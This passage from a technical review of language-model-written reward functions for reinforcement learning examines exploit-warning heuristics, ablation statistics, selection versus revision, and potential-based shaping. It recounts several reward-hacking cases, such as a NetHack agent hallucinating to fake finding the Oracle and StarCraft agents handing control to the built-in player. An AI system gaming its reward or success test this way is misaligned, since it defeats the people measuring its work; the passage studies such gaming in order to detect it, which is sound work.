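The exploit rule would catch the circling agent, which succeeded about 5% of the time, but it would also fire before the agent had learned to circle. An untrained agent choosing at random among the seven actions would pick "forward" about 91 times in 640 steps (640/7). With a bonus of 0.02 each time, it would collect about 1.83, well above the cut-off of 0.5. The warning would be useful because the bonus is a bad one, but it would not show what the agent had learned. That requires comparing the reward late in the probe with what a random agent earns.

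The rule can also flag a sound reward function. Suppose the code pays 0.5 once for the key and 0.5 once for the door, and the probe agent picks up the key in 80% of episodes, opens the door in 40% and reaches the goal in 15%. Its average reward is about 0.73, so the model is warned that its function has been exploited, although the agent is learning the steps in the right order. Checking each reward term separately would show this progress. Wang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, not proof of an exploit, and suggest raising the cut-off or switching the rule off when a probe shows useful progress despite low success. However, the warning in the prompt states without qualification, in capital letters, that reward hacking has been detected.

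An agent that collects a single bonus of 0.2 in every episode and never reaches the goal triggers none of the warnings. The rule for weak shaping can also lead to the wrong repair. If a bonus is never awarded because the code reads a missing `info` field, the warning suggests that the bonus is too small, but increasing it would have no effect.

Going by the published thresholds, no rule could have fired in the study's worked example, a DoorKey run, even though the first reward function gave a repeatable bonus for holding the key. The success rate was 29%, 67% and 78% in successive probes and 99% for the final agent. All three probe results were above the success limits of the first two rules, and the probes were too short for the third. To improve the function, the model used the existing code, the probe results and a standing list of mistakes to avoid.

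### Are the warnings often wrong?

To find out what each rule contributes, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the whole procedure with three seeds. These are the average success rates after full training, in per cent:

| Environment | All rules | No exploit rule | No weak-shaping rule | No stalling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 93 | 95 | 64 | 97 |
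| KeyCorridor | 71 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| UnlockPickup | 21 | 25 | 23 | 23 |

On KeyCorridor, the success rate was 71% with the exploit rule and 100% without it. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule raised false alarms, which led to unnecessary revisions that made the reward function worse. The table is poor evidence for false alarms, though they are possible.

The last column shows why a rise of 29 points may well be chance. The stalling rule couldn't fire, so the experiment that removed it in effect repeated the standard set-up, yet success on KeyCorridor fell by 53 points, from 71% to 18%. Across the study, six batches of the standard procedure on KeyCorridor, with between three and ten seeds each, also had widely varying averages: 87%, 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%.

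A second experiment suggests the opposite. Raising the exploit rule's reward cut-off makes it fire less often, so success should have risen if false alarms were lowering it. Instead, average success on KeyCorridor fell from 74% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 53% with 0.5 and 48% with 1.0. The standard deviations were around 40 points or more, so this trend isn't reliable either.

The proposed mechanism doesn't quite fit the procedure, either. The language model revises every function that falls short of 95% success in its probe, whether or not a rule fires. A false alarm therefore can't cause a revision, but it can change what the model reads beforehand. This could still do harm, since Wang and colleagues note that strong warnings may push the model to overcorrect.

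They kept the exploit rule partly because they saw it as a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup, although the table shows 21% success there with the rule and 25% without it. On DoorKey 8×8, success fell from 93% to 64% without the weak-shaping rule, which is about the drop that one failed run out of three would produce. To measure false alarms directly, someone would need to watch the probe agents, with and without warnings, and count how often each rule was wrong.

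### How long to probe, and how many times

Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the probes, again with three seeds for each length. The table gives the percentage success rate after full training, with the standard deviation.

| Environment | 300 episodes | 500 episodes | 800 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 67 ± 58 | 100 ± 1 | 98 ± 3 |
| KeyCorridor | 49 ± 43 | 40 ± 52 | 100 ± 0 |

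The DoorKey figure is low because one run ended at 0%, while the other two succeeded. On KeyCorridor, all three runs with the longest probes reached 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer probes give the model less noisy results and can help on hard tasks.

The conclusion is plausible, since a poor success rate after 300 episodes may only mean that the agent has had too little time. But three successes out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 37%. Even if all three runs succeeded with one setting and all three failed with another, a split this clean would appear in one out of ten random shuffles of the six runs. The 40% at 500 episodes also comes from one of the six batches that ranged from 35% to 87%, so part of the jump to 100% may be due to bad luck in that batch.

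Five runs can also mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs on the simulated runner HalfCheetah that differed only in their random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016). *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares the rates of false positives and false negatives for such tests at a given number of seeds.

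One trial run is enough to show that a reward function has an exploit, if the reviewer can see the agent circling in a video and receiving the bonus for it in the log. A reviewer needs many more runs to show that a reward function has no exploits, or that one trial length is better than another.

A trial run may also show no exploit because it ended too soon. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models of two sizes on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, 325 runs in all, and recorded the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers used a loophole. That step varied between repeated runs of the same training setup. When they used the median of five runs to predict the median of five others, the prediction was off by 24% on average.

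Some models that exploited the loophole more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark, so the initial rate alone didn't predict the timing. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem also affected it. These results come from language models on coding tasks, so the step counts don't carry over to a grid world. They are still a good reason to keep the separate logs running during full training, and to probe again after changing the learning settings even if the reward function stays the same.

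### Tasks without a success signal

The exploit rule failed completely when Wang and colleagues first applied it to running and hopping, where the environment's success flag was always false. The program counted this as a success rate of zero, and average rewards were around 2,000, about 4,000 times the cut-off, so the rule flagged an exploit after every probe. The language model was told this each time, and it removed shaping terms that had been helping.

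For these tasks, Wang and colleagues then switched off the rules based on success and looked at the trend of the return instead. The new program splits the probe in half and compares the average returns, r₁ for the first half and r₂ for the second. It reports a decline if

r₂ < 0.9 × r₁

and stagnation if r₂ differs from r₁ by less than 5% of r₁. They also rewrote the prompt. It no longer mentions the success rate, and it advises the model to reward speed milestones and stability and to keep each bonus below 10% of a typical episode's return.

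The false warnings stopped, but the agents didn't clearly improve. These are average returns with standard deviations, from six seeds for the new rules and ten for the rest:

| Reward function | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| The environment's own | 1,864 ± 749 | 453 ± 104 |
| Generated, no revision | 2,190 ± 405 | 485 ± 101 |
| Revised with the faulty exploit rule | 2,040 ± 685 | 525 ± 161 |
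| Revised with the trend rules | 2,215 ± 485 | 472 ± 112 |

On HalfCheetah, the trend rules did about as well as no revision, and on Hopper they scored slightly below the faulty rule. The problem on Hopper seems mainly to be too little training. With the environment's own reward and 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000, the return there was 882, far above anything in the table.

The trend rules can show that learning is unstable or has stopped, but they don't detect exploits. An agent that is getting better at an exploit has a rising return, so it triggers neither warning. The formulas also assume positive returns. If a reward consists mostly of penalties and the return improves from −100 to −95, the program reports a decline because −95 is less than −90.

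Detecting an exploit in a running or hopping task requires a second measurement that the agent doesn't train on, such as the distance covered or the share of time spent upright. If the task has no success test, the log should record the result as missing, not as false. The illustrative function above then finds no failed episodes to compare and returns two zeros, which readers can recognize as the absence of a verdict.

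### When the success test is wrong

The comparison so far assumes that the success test is reliable. If the agent can exploit the test too, the generated reward and the success rate rise together, and nothing in the log looks wrong.

This happened in *NetHack*, a game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The environment gave a reward of 50 for finding her and nothing otherwise. To guide the agents, they had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens." and "It's solid stone.", and trained a second model to turn these preferences into rewards. The added reward was learned from a language model's judgements rather than generated as code, but it served the same purpose as a shaping term.

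With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes (Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, give 40%). No earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations. When Klissarov and colleagues looked at the agent's behavior, they found that it almost never left the first level.

The agent waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. It then stayed close to a monster without attacking, and if it survived long enough, the monster came to look like the Oracle. The environment checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

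Agents trained on the environment's reward alone never found this trick. The learned reward encouraged fighting and survival, which the agent needed to live long enough to meet a yellow mold. A helpful learned reward can thus expose a flaw in a task reward that had seemed safe. Checking that the code passes the sparse `reward` through unchanged doesn't rule this out.

Rewording the prompt to Llama 2, while keeping nearly the same meaning, produced an agent that went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Both agents were trained with the same faulty success test. Good behavior in a trial run therefore doesn't show that the test is sound, because an agent trained on the next version of the reward may exploit the flaw.

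Klissarov and colleagues also corrected the test so that finding the Oracle counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained on the corrected task still learned to reach her, though less often. Logging the deepest level reached would have made the original flaw easy to spot, since an agent can't meet the Oracle on level one.

A second measurement like this should record something that must be true if the success is real. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent rewarded for obtaining items. It learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment, which made the item appear in the inventory without being crafted. The reward code counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it. The agent would have failed a test that required it to place the crafting table, not just have one in its inventory.

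In another of their cases, teams of agents trained to fight in *StarCraft II* earned more and more reward, and the researchers thought that training was going well. When they watched, they saw the agents leave the area where they could control their units. The game's built-in player then took over the units and fought competently. It would have been useful to also measure the share of commands that came from the trained agents.

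## Correcting the function by re-prompting, refinement or search

Sometimes a reviewer can identify the faulty line and fix it by hand, for example by deleting a bonus of 0.02. But often the trial run shows only that the agent fails, and the reviewer has to get a better function from the language model.

A reviewer can correct the function in four ways: by writing a fuller first prompt, having the model revise its function using a diagnosis, generating several functions and keeping the best, or running a longer search that repeatedly generates and tests functions. Since calling the model takes little compute, the main difference between these methods is how much training each one needs.

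### Revision guided by a diagnosis

Wang and colleagues report that guided revision raised agents' success rate on DoorKey 8×8 from 58.3% with the reward functions Claude Haiku 4.5 first wrote to 97.6% after up to three revisions. On KeyCorridor, the rate rose from 31.2% to 86.7%.

To find out which part of the feedback mattered, they took parts of it away. In the barest version, the model received its code, the success rate, the average reward and a request for something better. A second version added a fixed list of mistakes to avoid, and the full version also included warnings triggered by the probe run. These are success rates in per cent, from nine or ten seeds:

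| What the model received | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to revise | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 15.8 ± 7.8 |
| Metrics only | 68.6 ± 38.9 | 11.5 ± 10.1 | 6.8 ± 7.7 |
| Metrics and fixed list | 87.6 ± 30.6 | 70.7 ± 42.9 | Not tested |
| Metrics, list and warnings | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 24.3 ± 10.3 |

Revision with full feedback outscored revision from metrics alone by 29 points on DoorKey (95% interval 8 to 54) and by 75 points on KeyCorridor (95% interval 56 to 91). Revision from metrics alone scored below no revision on two of the three tasks, so asking for another attempt without saying what is wrong may make the result worse.

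Most of the gain seems to come from the fixed list, though. Its three entries are a ban on per-step bonuses, a note that MiniGrid's action numbers are not directions, and a warning that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small, with a recommendation to track the agent's progress by its position. The last entry is more a design hint than a diagnosis, and a person had to know the tasks to write it.

The evidence that the warnings help is weak. They came with a further gain of 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but the intervals for both gains include zero. The DoorKey gain depends on a single run that reached 1% without the warnings and 100% with them. The other nine runs without warnings averaged about 97%, the same as the full version. The warnings may have improved that single run, or the model may have written a better function by chance.

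Revising a generated shaping reward can also work less well than removing it. On LavaGap, agents succeeded 54.4% of the time after guided revision and 64.4% with no shaping. When the environment has its own trusted reward, removing the generated shaping is worth testing as an option.

### A fuller first prompt

If most of the improvement comes from a fixed list, the first prompt could include similar warnings. Wang and colleagues' longer prompt does this, and also gives the full list of actions and fields. Haiku's first attempts did about 21 points better with the longer prompt than with the short one on both DoorKey and KeyCorridor. Each difference is about one standard error (own calculation), so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the longer prompt needs no extra calls or probe runs.

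It also seems to prevent some coding errors. An automatic check of the accepted functions found no undocumented fields or invalid action numbers, though the check couldn't detect a valid number used for the wrong action.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether revision still helps after a good first prompt. They compared each first function with its revised version, using the same prompt and training seed for both. Each row covers ten pairs, with success rates in per cent and changes in percentage points.

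| Model | Task | After revision | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 94.6 | +15.4 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 46.5 | −5.6 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.9 | +8.8 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 99.9 | +15.7 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.6 | +0.1 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 77.9 | +15.2 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

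Wang and colleagues made six comparisons, any of which could have shown a difference by chance, so they applied a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each one. None of the six differences was statistically significant after the correction.

Revision may still have an effect even where the difference isn't significant. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten pairs improved and six tied. The test calculates the probability that chance alone would put all the nonzero differences on one side. For four differences this is 2 in 16, or 0.125, which isn't significant even before the correction. The ties probably come from first functions that were already close to perfect. Revision may well have fixed the other four, but four cases are too few to establish it.

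Haiku's result on KeyCorridor is harder to explain. The fuller prompt followed by revision gave 46.5%, compared with 86.7% for the short prompt followed by revision. The fuller prompt leaves out the advice to track position, and that advice may have helped on this task. But other batches with the advice averaged as little as 35%, so chance could also explain much of the gap.

### Choosing among several functions

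The reviewer can also ask for three independent functions, probe each and train on the best, instead of revising one. Wang and colleagues did this with a total of 4,500 episodes, the most that guided revision uses. The success rate was 92.3% on DoorKey, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. Guided revision averaged higher on the first two tasks and the same on the third, but statistical tests found no significant difference between the methods on any task.

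A simple calculation predicts the first two results fairly well. Suppose that each function either works or doesn't, works with probability p, and that the probe always identifies a working one. At least one of three functions then works with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

If p is the success rate of first attempts, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts works is 93% for DoorKey (p = 0.583) and 67% for KeyCorridor (p = 0.312). Selection is therefore attractive when some first attempts are good. If only one function in twenty works, that chance falls to 14%.

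Another experiment with the fuller prompt combined selection and revision. Haiku wrote two functions, and the program probed both and kept the better one. Haiku then wrote two revisions from the metrics, without any triggered warnings, and the program trained an agent on the best of the four. Each probe lasted 375 episodes, so the totals of four calls and 4,500 episodes matched the maximum for guided revision.

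| Task | Guided revision | Small population | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 94.6 ± 6.3 | 98.4 ± 2.1 | −3.8 | −8.1 to 0.1 |
| KeyCorridor | 46.5 ± 37.5 | 61.7 ± 41.1 | −15.2 | −43.0 to 12.7 |

The population method had the higher average on both tasks, though neither difference is statistically significant. Its structural advantage is that it goes back to whichever function did best. Guided revision always trains on the newest version, even if the last change made the function worse, and the version produced by the third revision is never probed. With one more probe, guided revision could also go back to the best function, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that variant.

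### New functions or longer training

Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five seeds, which can help in deciding whether to spend time on a new function or on more training after an agent fails. If the function determines the outcome, the five agents trained on any one function get similar results, while the average results differ widely between functions.

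To estimate the variance due to the function, they compared two quantities. MS_function measures how far apart the averages for the five functions are, and MS_rest measures the variation left over once the average effects of function and seed have been removed. The estimate is

(MS_function − MS_rest) / 5

with negative results set to zero. The same calculation gives the part due to the seed. The remainder includes cases where a function works with one seed but not another. These are the shares in per cent, with 95% intervals in brackets:

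| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96 (66–100) | 0 (0–13) | 4 (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50 (0–90) | 0 (0–51) | 50 (6–94) |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19 (0–70) | 23 (0–100) | 57 (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7 (0–63) | 30 (0–81) | 63 (13–93) |

Only the DoorKey result is precise enough to act on, and it supports generating a new function rather than running another seed. On Hopper, the estimate suggests that swapping one generated function for another changes little, but the interval extends to a share of 63%. A low share doesn't prove that the functions are good, since five equally bad functions would also produce a low share.

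The analysis compares seeds at a fixed training length, so it can't show what longer training would do, but other runs in the study trained for longer. With 50% more episodes, the unrevised functions for DoorKey stayed at 57.9%, while those for KeyCorridor rose from 31.2% to 54.8%. On Hopper, 60% more training on the environment's own reward nearly doubled the return. Longer training is therefore worth trying on KeyCorridor and Hopper before asking for new functions, but it would probably not help on DoorKey.

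### Whether short-run rankings last

Selection depends on short training runs ranking the reward functions correctly. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RHYVE* with a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet. They saved a partly trained agent, copied it, trained each copy briefly on a different reward function, and compared the copies on the same task measure. Because all copies start from the same agent, chance differences in earlier training don't affect the ranking.

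The table shows which of three structured reward functions, here called A, B and C, won and how often that winner came first when Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison. A tick marks results that met their standard for a reliable ranking, which required the same winner at least 75% of the time and a lead clearly above a small minimum.

| Training before the comparison | 50 more updates | 100 more | 200 more | 400 more |
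|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 updates | A, 75% | A, 50% | A, 50% | A, 50% |
| 1,000 | B, 100% | C, 50% | C, 100% ✓ | C, 100% ✓ |
| 1,500 | B, 75% ✓ | B, 100% ✓ | C, 50% | C, 100% ✓ |
| 2,000 | B, 50% | B, 50% | C, 50% | C, 100% |

Function A wins every comparison at 500 updates and none afterwards. Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative once the agent is competent enough, but their grid only partly supports this. No comparison at 2,000 updates meets the standard. At 1,500 updates, B reliably ranks first in the shorter runs and C in the longest ones, so a ranking can be repeatable and still change with further training.

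This matters for the MiniGrid probes, which always start with an untrained agent. A function that gets such an agent moving may look better than one that would work well later in training. One response is to use the first kind early and then switch to the second. On the cabinet task, training for 50 epochs on an easier dense reward and then switching to the task reward raised the average peak success rate from 0.215 to 0.389 and the final rate from 0.022 to 0.163. Results varied so much between seeds that the peak difference wasn't significant (p = 0.305). Giving the direct method the computing time spent on comparisons raised its peak to 0.339, but its final rate was still only 0.019.

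With functions written by language models, the benefit of switching at epoch 50 depended on the pool. The switch raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one pool, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. The schedule therefore needs testing on seeds not used in the final evaluation.

Larger pools are also harder to rank. On the cabinet task, the short comparisons identified the best function every time with pools of three or five but only half the time with ten, though it was always in the top three. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, the best of ten made the top three only half the time. With many candidates, it is safer to use short runs to shortlist functions and then train those for longer. Larger pools also take more time, with the cabinet task rising from 1,732 seconds for three functions to 5,850 for ten.

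### Larger searches

Reward searches from 2026 typically test around a hundred functions per task. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) allows each method 72 or 128 functions, and *MLREF* (2026) runs three searches of 27 functions each and keeps the best result.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 reward functions in each of five rounds. In the first round, the language model Qwen3-Max writes freely. After that, it works from three prompts. One asks for functions unlike the best so far, one for small changes that make the best function more stable, and one for combinations of two good functions. The second round uses these prompts 12, 2 and 2 times, and the last round 0, 8 and 8 times. The program always keeps the five best functions found, so good ones aren't lost after a poor round. At the end, it retrains agents on the best function with five seeds.

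Chang and colleagues compared R2E with Eureka and two later systems: REvolve, which evolves a population of functions, and RF-Agent, which searches a tree of revisions. All four used the same language model and evaluation budget. A score of 1 means a function did as well as the human-written reward, and a score of 0 means it did as well as a sparse reward.

| System | Reported average, six tasks | Average without the cabinet task (calculated) |
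|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

(The individual scores for REvolve give an average of 1.97, not 1.85.) R2E had the highest average on every task, but most of its lead comes from the cabinet task. The human reward succeeds there only 12% of the time, so R2E's perfect success rate counts as a score of 8.1. Without that task, its lead over Eureka shrinks from 1.03 to 0.23. The five final seeds measure how much training varies for one winning function, but a second search might have found a better or worse function.

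Chang and colleagues also varied the size of the search. Scores on Ant, a walking task, and AllegroHand, a robot-hand task, use each task's own measure. The score on Pen, a two-handed task, is the success rate.

| Rounds × functions per round | Total | Ant | AllegroHand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.6 | 0.39 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 0.60 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 0.75 |
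| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 0.65 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.4 | 0.90 |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.68 | 24.1 | 0.92 |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 7.98 | 24.4 | 0.95 |

Forty functions written over five rounds did better on all three tasks than 48 written over three rounds, which suggests that feedback between rounds helps. The gains flatten after about 80 functions. But the table has no row for 80 functions written independently in a single round, so it's hard to tell how much of the final score comes from feedback and how much from more attempts.

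Two papers on program search, neither about reward functions, suggest that comparison is worth making. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the best split between separate starts and further rounds depends on the task, the method and the budget. On one of their five tasks, the method that looked worst with one start was the best with forty. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with far fewer tokens.

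However, a search can succeed even when the first round produces no working function to select. On a task in which two robot hands lift a pot, R2E's first round scored zero, but later rounds produced a working function. The choice of language model also affects the score. On the ShadowHand task, Eureka scored 4.9 with Qwen3-Max and 7.9 with GPT-5.4, while R2E scored 9.0 with Qwen3-Max.

### A decision procedure

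The evidence doesn't establish a single best method, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones:

1. If the code contains an identifiable fault, correct it by hand and repeat the tests on made-up trajectories.
2. If the prompt didn't explain every action and field, complete it and generate a new function.
3. Run a probe. If the agent is still improving and the function ranks success well above failure, train for longer before changing the reward.
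4. If the probe fails, generate two more functions independently and probe them under the same conditions. If the environment has a trusted reward, probe that without shaping too.
5. If none works well, give the model the best function and a specific description of its fault. Probe every revision and keep the best version, which may not be the newest.
6. Run a large search only if training is cheap and the success test has held up under inspection, because the search will favour any function that exploits a flaw in the test.
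7. Retrain on the chosen function with several new seeds, since a function that won a comparison may have been lucky.

Selection comes before revision in this list because it doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis and the probes can run in parallel. Someone who already knows what is wrong can go straight to revision.

The table lists the model calls and training each method needs for one function on DoorKey, using Wang and colleagues' settings. It leaves out the final retraining on new seeds and any extra calls to replace code that doesn't run.

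| Method | Model calls | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller first prompt, no probe | 1 | 3,000 |
| Guided revision | 1 to 4 | 3,500 to 4,500 |
| Best of three | 3 | 4,500 |
| Small population | 4 | 4,500 |
| Search over 80 functions with 500-episode probes (calculated) | About 80 | 43,000 |

Model calls are cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.49 for 466 calls, or about two cents each, and Chang and colleagues paid less than $0.14 per task for a whole search. Training is the main expense, and episode counts can hide how much it varies because episodes differ in length. On DoorKey 8×8, a direct solution takes about 18 steps and a failed episode can take 640, so probing a bad function may take around 35 times as much simulation (640/18) as probing a good one. Stopping hopeless probes early could therefore save more than making fewer model calls, as long as agents that learn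 slowly still have time to show progress.

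## Rewriting shaping as a difference of potentials

If people trust the environment's reward, a reviewer can rewrite the shaping as a difference of potentials instead of judging each generated bonus. The language model then supplies only a potential Φ, and fixed code adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the task reward. By the 1999 theorem, this leaves the best policy unchanged however poor the potential is. Wang and colleagues point out that most shaping in practice still consists of bonuses for subgoals.

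### Making the change

The reviewer first deletes the generated bonuses and makes sure that the environment's own reward passes through unchanged. The model then writes one function that takes a state and returns a number. For DoorKey, the result might look like this:

```python
# Illustrative code
def potential(s):                      # the model writes only this
    if s["door_open"]:
        return 0.5
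    return 0.2 if s["has_key"] else 0.0

def shaped_reward(reward, s, s_next, ended, gamma):   # fixed code
    phi_next = 0.0 if ended else potential(s_next)
    return reward + gamma * phi_next - potential(s)
```

Fixed code also fills in `s` from the simulator, so the model can't misread a field name.

With γ = 0.99, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.198 for picking up the key, −0.002 for each step while holding it, and −0.2 for dropping it. After discounting, the rewards for picking up and dropping the key add up to zero, so the code doesn't need a flag to stop the agent from collecting the pickup bonus repeatedly. The shaping reward for the step into the goal is −0.5, which takes back what the agent received earlier rather than penalizing success. On the 18-step route, the total reward for that last step is still 0.47 (arithmetic).

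The implementation is easy to test. If the last potential is zero, the discounted shaping terms must add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does:

```python
# Illustrative code
def check_shaping(terms, phi_start, gamma):
    total = sum(gamma**t * f for t, f in enumerate(terms))
    assert abs(total + phi_start) < 1e-6
```

Random actions are good enough for this test, but the episodes should cover every way an episode can end. It also helps to run the test with random numbers in place of Φ, including large negative ones, because a sensible potential can hide a mistake.

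### Leaving out the discount factor

The easiest mistake is to write Φ(next) − Φ(current), which looks like a natural measure of progress. It differs from the correct term by a payment at every step:

Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

Suppose an agent stands one step from a goal worth 1, in a state with a potential of 2. These are its returns from that point with γ = 0.99 (arithmetic):

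| Shaping term | Finish now | Stay there for ever |
|---|---|---|
| γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | −1 | −2 |
| Φ(next) − Φ(current) | −1 | 0 |

The correct term subtracts 0.02 from the agent's reward for each step it stays, so finishing is better by exactly the value of the goal. Without the discount factor, staying has no penalty and becomes the better choice. Keeping the potential below the goal reward would have prevented this exploit, but the extra rewards would remain.

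The shaping code must also use the same γ as the training algorithm. If someone copies code with γ = 0.99 into a set-up that trains with 0.999, staying in a state with a potential of 1 still brings a penalty of 0.01 per step, but the discounted penalties now add up to 10 instead of 1. The agent can gain by retreating to a state with a lower potential, which is the opposite of what the shaping should encourage.

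Processing the rewards after shaping can also break the cancellation. Suppose a robot arm lifts an object in five stages that each raise the potential by 0.1, and dropping the object lowers it by 0.5. If the training code clips every reward to between −0.1 and 0.1, each lift and drop earns a net 0.4 before discounting. The test should therefore use the rewards the learning algorithm receives, after any clipping or rescaling. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treats the guarantee as depending on further conditions when training uses reward normalisation or stored experience.

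### The end of an episode

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) shows why the potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends. Otherwise the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T), where s_T is the last state, depends on where and when the episode ends, so it can change the best policy.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, describe a system that uses a language model's progress scores as potentials. They argue that this preserves the best policy however wrong the scores are, and they check the claim on a problem with three states.

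The agent starts in state 0. Moving forward takes it to state 1 and then to state 2, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. In either of the first two states it can instead choose "stay", which gives a reward of −0.1 and puts it back in state 0. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the end has a return of 0.90.

Hounwanou and colleagues try four potentials, and the best policy stays the same each time. For a potential of 1 in every state, they report a shaped return of 0.71. This equals

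0.90 − 1 + 0.81

where 0.81 is γ² times the potential of the final state. With a final potential of zero, the return would have been −0.10, so their code didn't set it to zero. The test couldn't reveal the problem because a positive final potential rewards the agent for finishing, which was already the best policy.

A final potential of −3 does reveal it. The returns below leave out −Φ(start), which is the same for every behaviour (arithmetic).

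| Behaviour | Final potential 0 | Final potential −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Go forward twice and finish | 0.90 | −1.53 |
| Alternate between forward and "stay" for ever | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Choose "stay" for ever | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Finishing is now the worst of the three. It stops being the best policy once the final potential falls below about −1.70.

The proof assumes a process that never stops, in which the agent would remain in the final state and receive a reward of (γ − 1)Φ(s_T) on every later step. Those rewards would cancel the leftover term. The published algorithm stops when the episode ends, so the agent never receives them. Setting the final potential to zero has the same effect as giving the agent all of them at once.

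The system's own scores are never negative, so they can't produce a potential of −3, but positive potentials can also cause trouble. Suppose the code sets the potential to zero when the agent reaches the goal but not when it steps into lava. If the lava square has a potential of 0.9 and the agent reaches it in 10 steps, the leftover term is worth 0.81, calculated with γ = 0.99. At the same discount, reaching a goal worth 1 in 40 steps is worth only 0.68, so the agent does better by stepping into the lava.

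Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also recommend a zero potential when an episode reaches its time limit. That is correct if the learning algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending. Some training code instead adds the estimated value of the last state, because the task could have continued. With shaping, that estimate already contains −Φ(s_T), so the code has to keep the state's real potential in the final shaping term to cancel it. The discounted shaping terms should then add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

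*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the final potential is zero and only the goal gives a reward, all episodes that miss the goal have the same shaped return. An agent that nearly succeeded gets the same total as one that did nothing. The paper's method therefore keeps nonzero final potentials to speed up learning, and gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

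An algorithm that estimates the value of each state can still learn from the timing of shaping rewards, but one that compares only the total rewards of whole episodes can't. In GRPO, for example, all responses to one question start from the same state, so correct shaping shifts their totals by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes the shift.

### Subgoals that change

The system of Hounwanou and colleagues has another problem. The language model writes a list of subgoals, such as "pick up the key" and "open the door", and scores how close the agent is to the current one. The potential therefore depends on both the state and the subgoal. In the algorithm as printed, the shaping term for step t is

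γΦ(s_{t+1}, g_t) − Φ(s_t, g_t)

which scores both states against the old subgoal g_t. If the subgoal changes after this step, the next term subtracts Φ(s_{t+1}, new), although the previous one added γΦ(s_{t+1}, old). Writing s for s_{t+1}, the return contains an uncancelled

γ^(t+1) [Φ(s, old) − Φ(s, new)]

An agent that has just finished a subgoal might score 1 on the old subgoal and 0.1 on the new one. Switching subgoals then adds 0.9 to the return, discounted to the time of the switch, so it acts like an ordinary bonus for completing the old subgoal. The proof wrongly treats the terms from these switches as cancelling, so the claimed guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm as written.

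The agent may also be able to earn the bonus repeatedly, because the planner can revise its list of subgoals during an episode. Suppose the agent fetches the key, and the subgoal changes to "open the door". The agent then drops the key and walks away, losing little reward because its score for opening the door was already low. If the planner adds "pick up the key" again, the agent can earn the same reward a second time. Whether this earns more reward than finishing the task depends on how long each round takes.

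The corrected term scores each state against the subgoal that applies when the agent is in that state:

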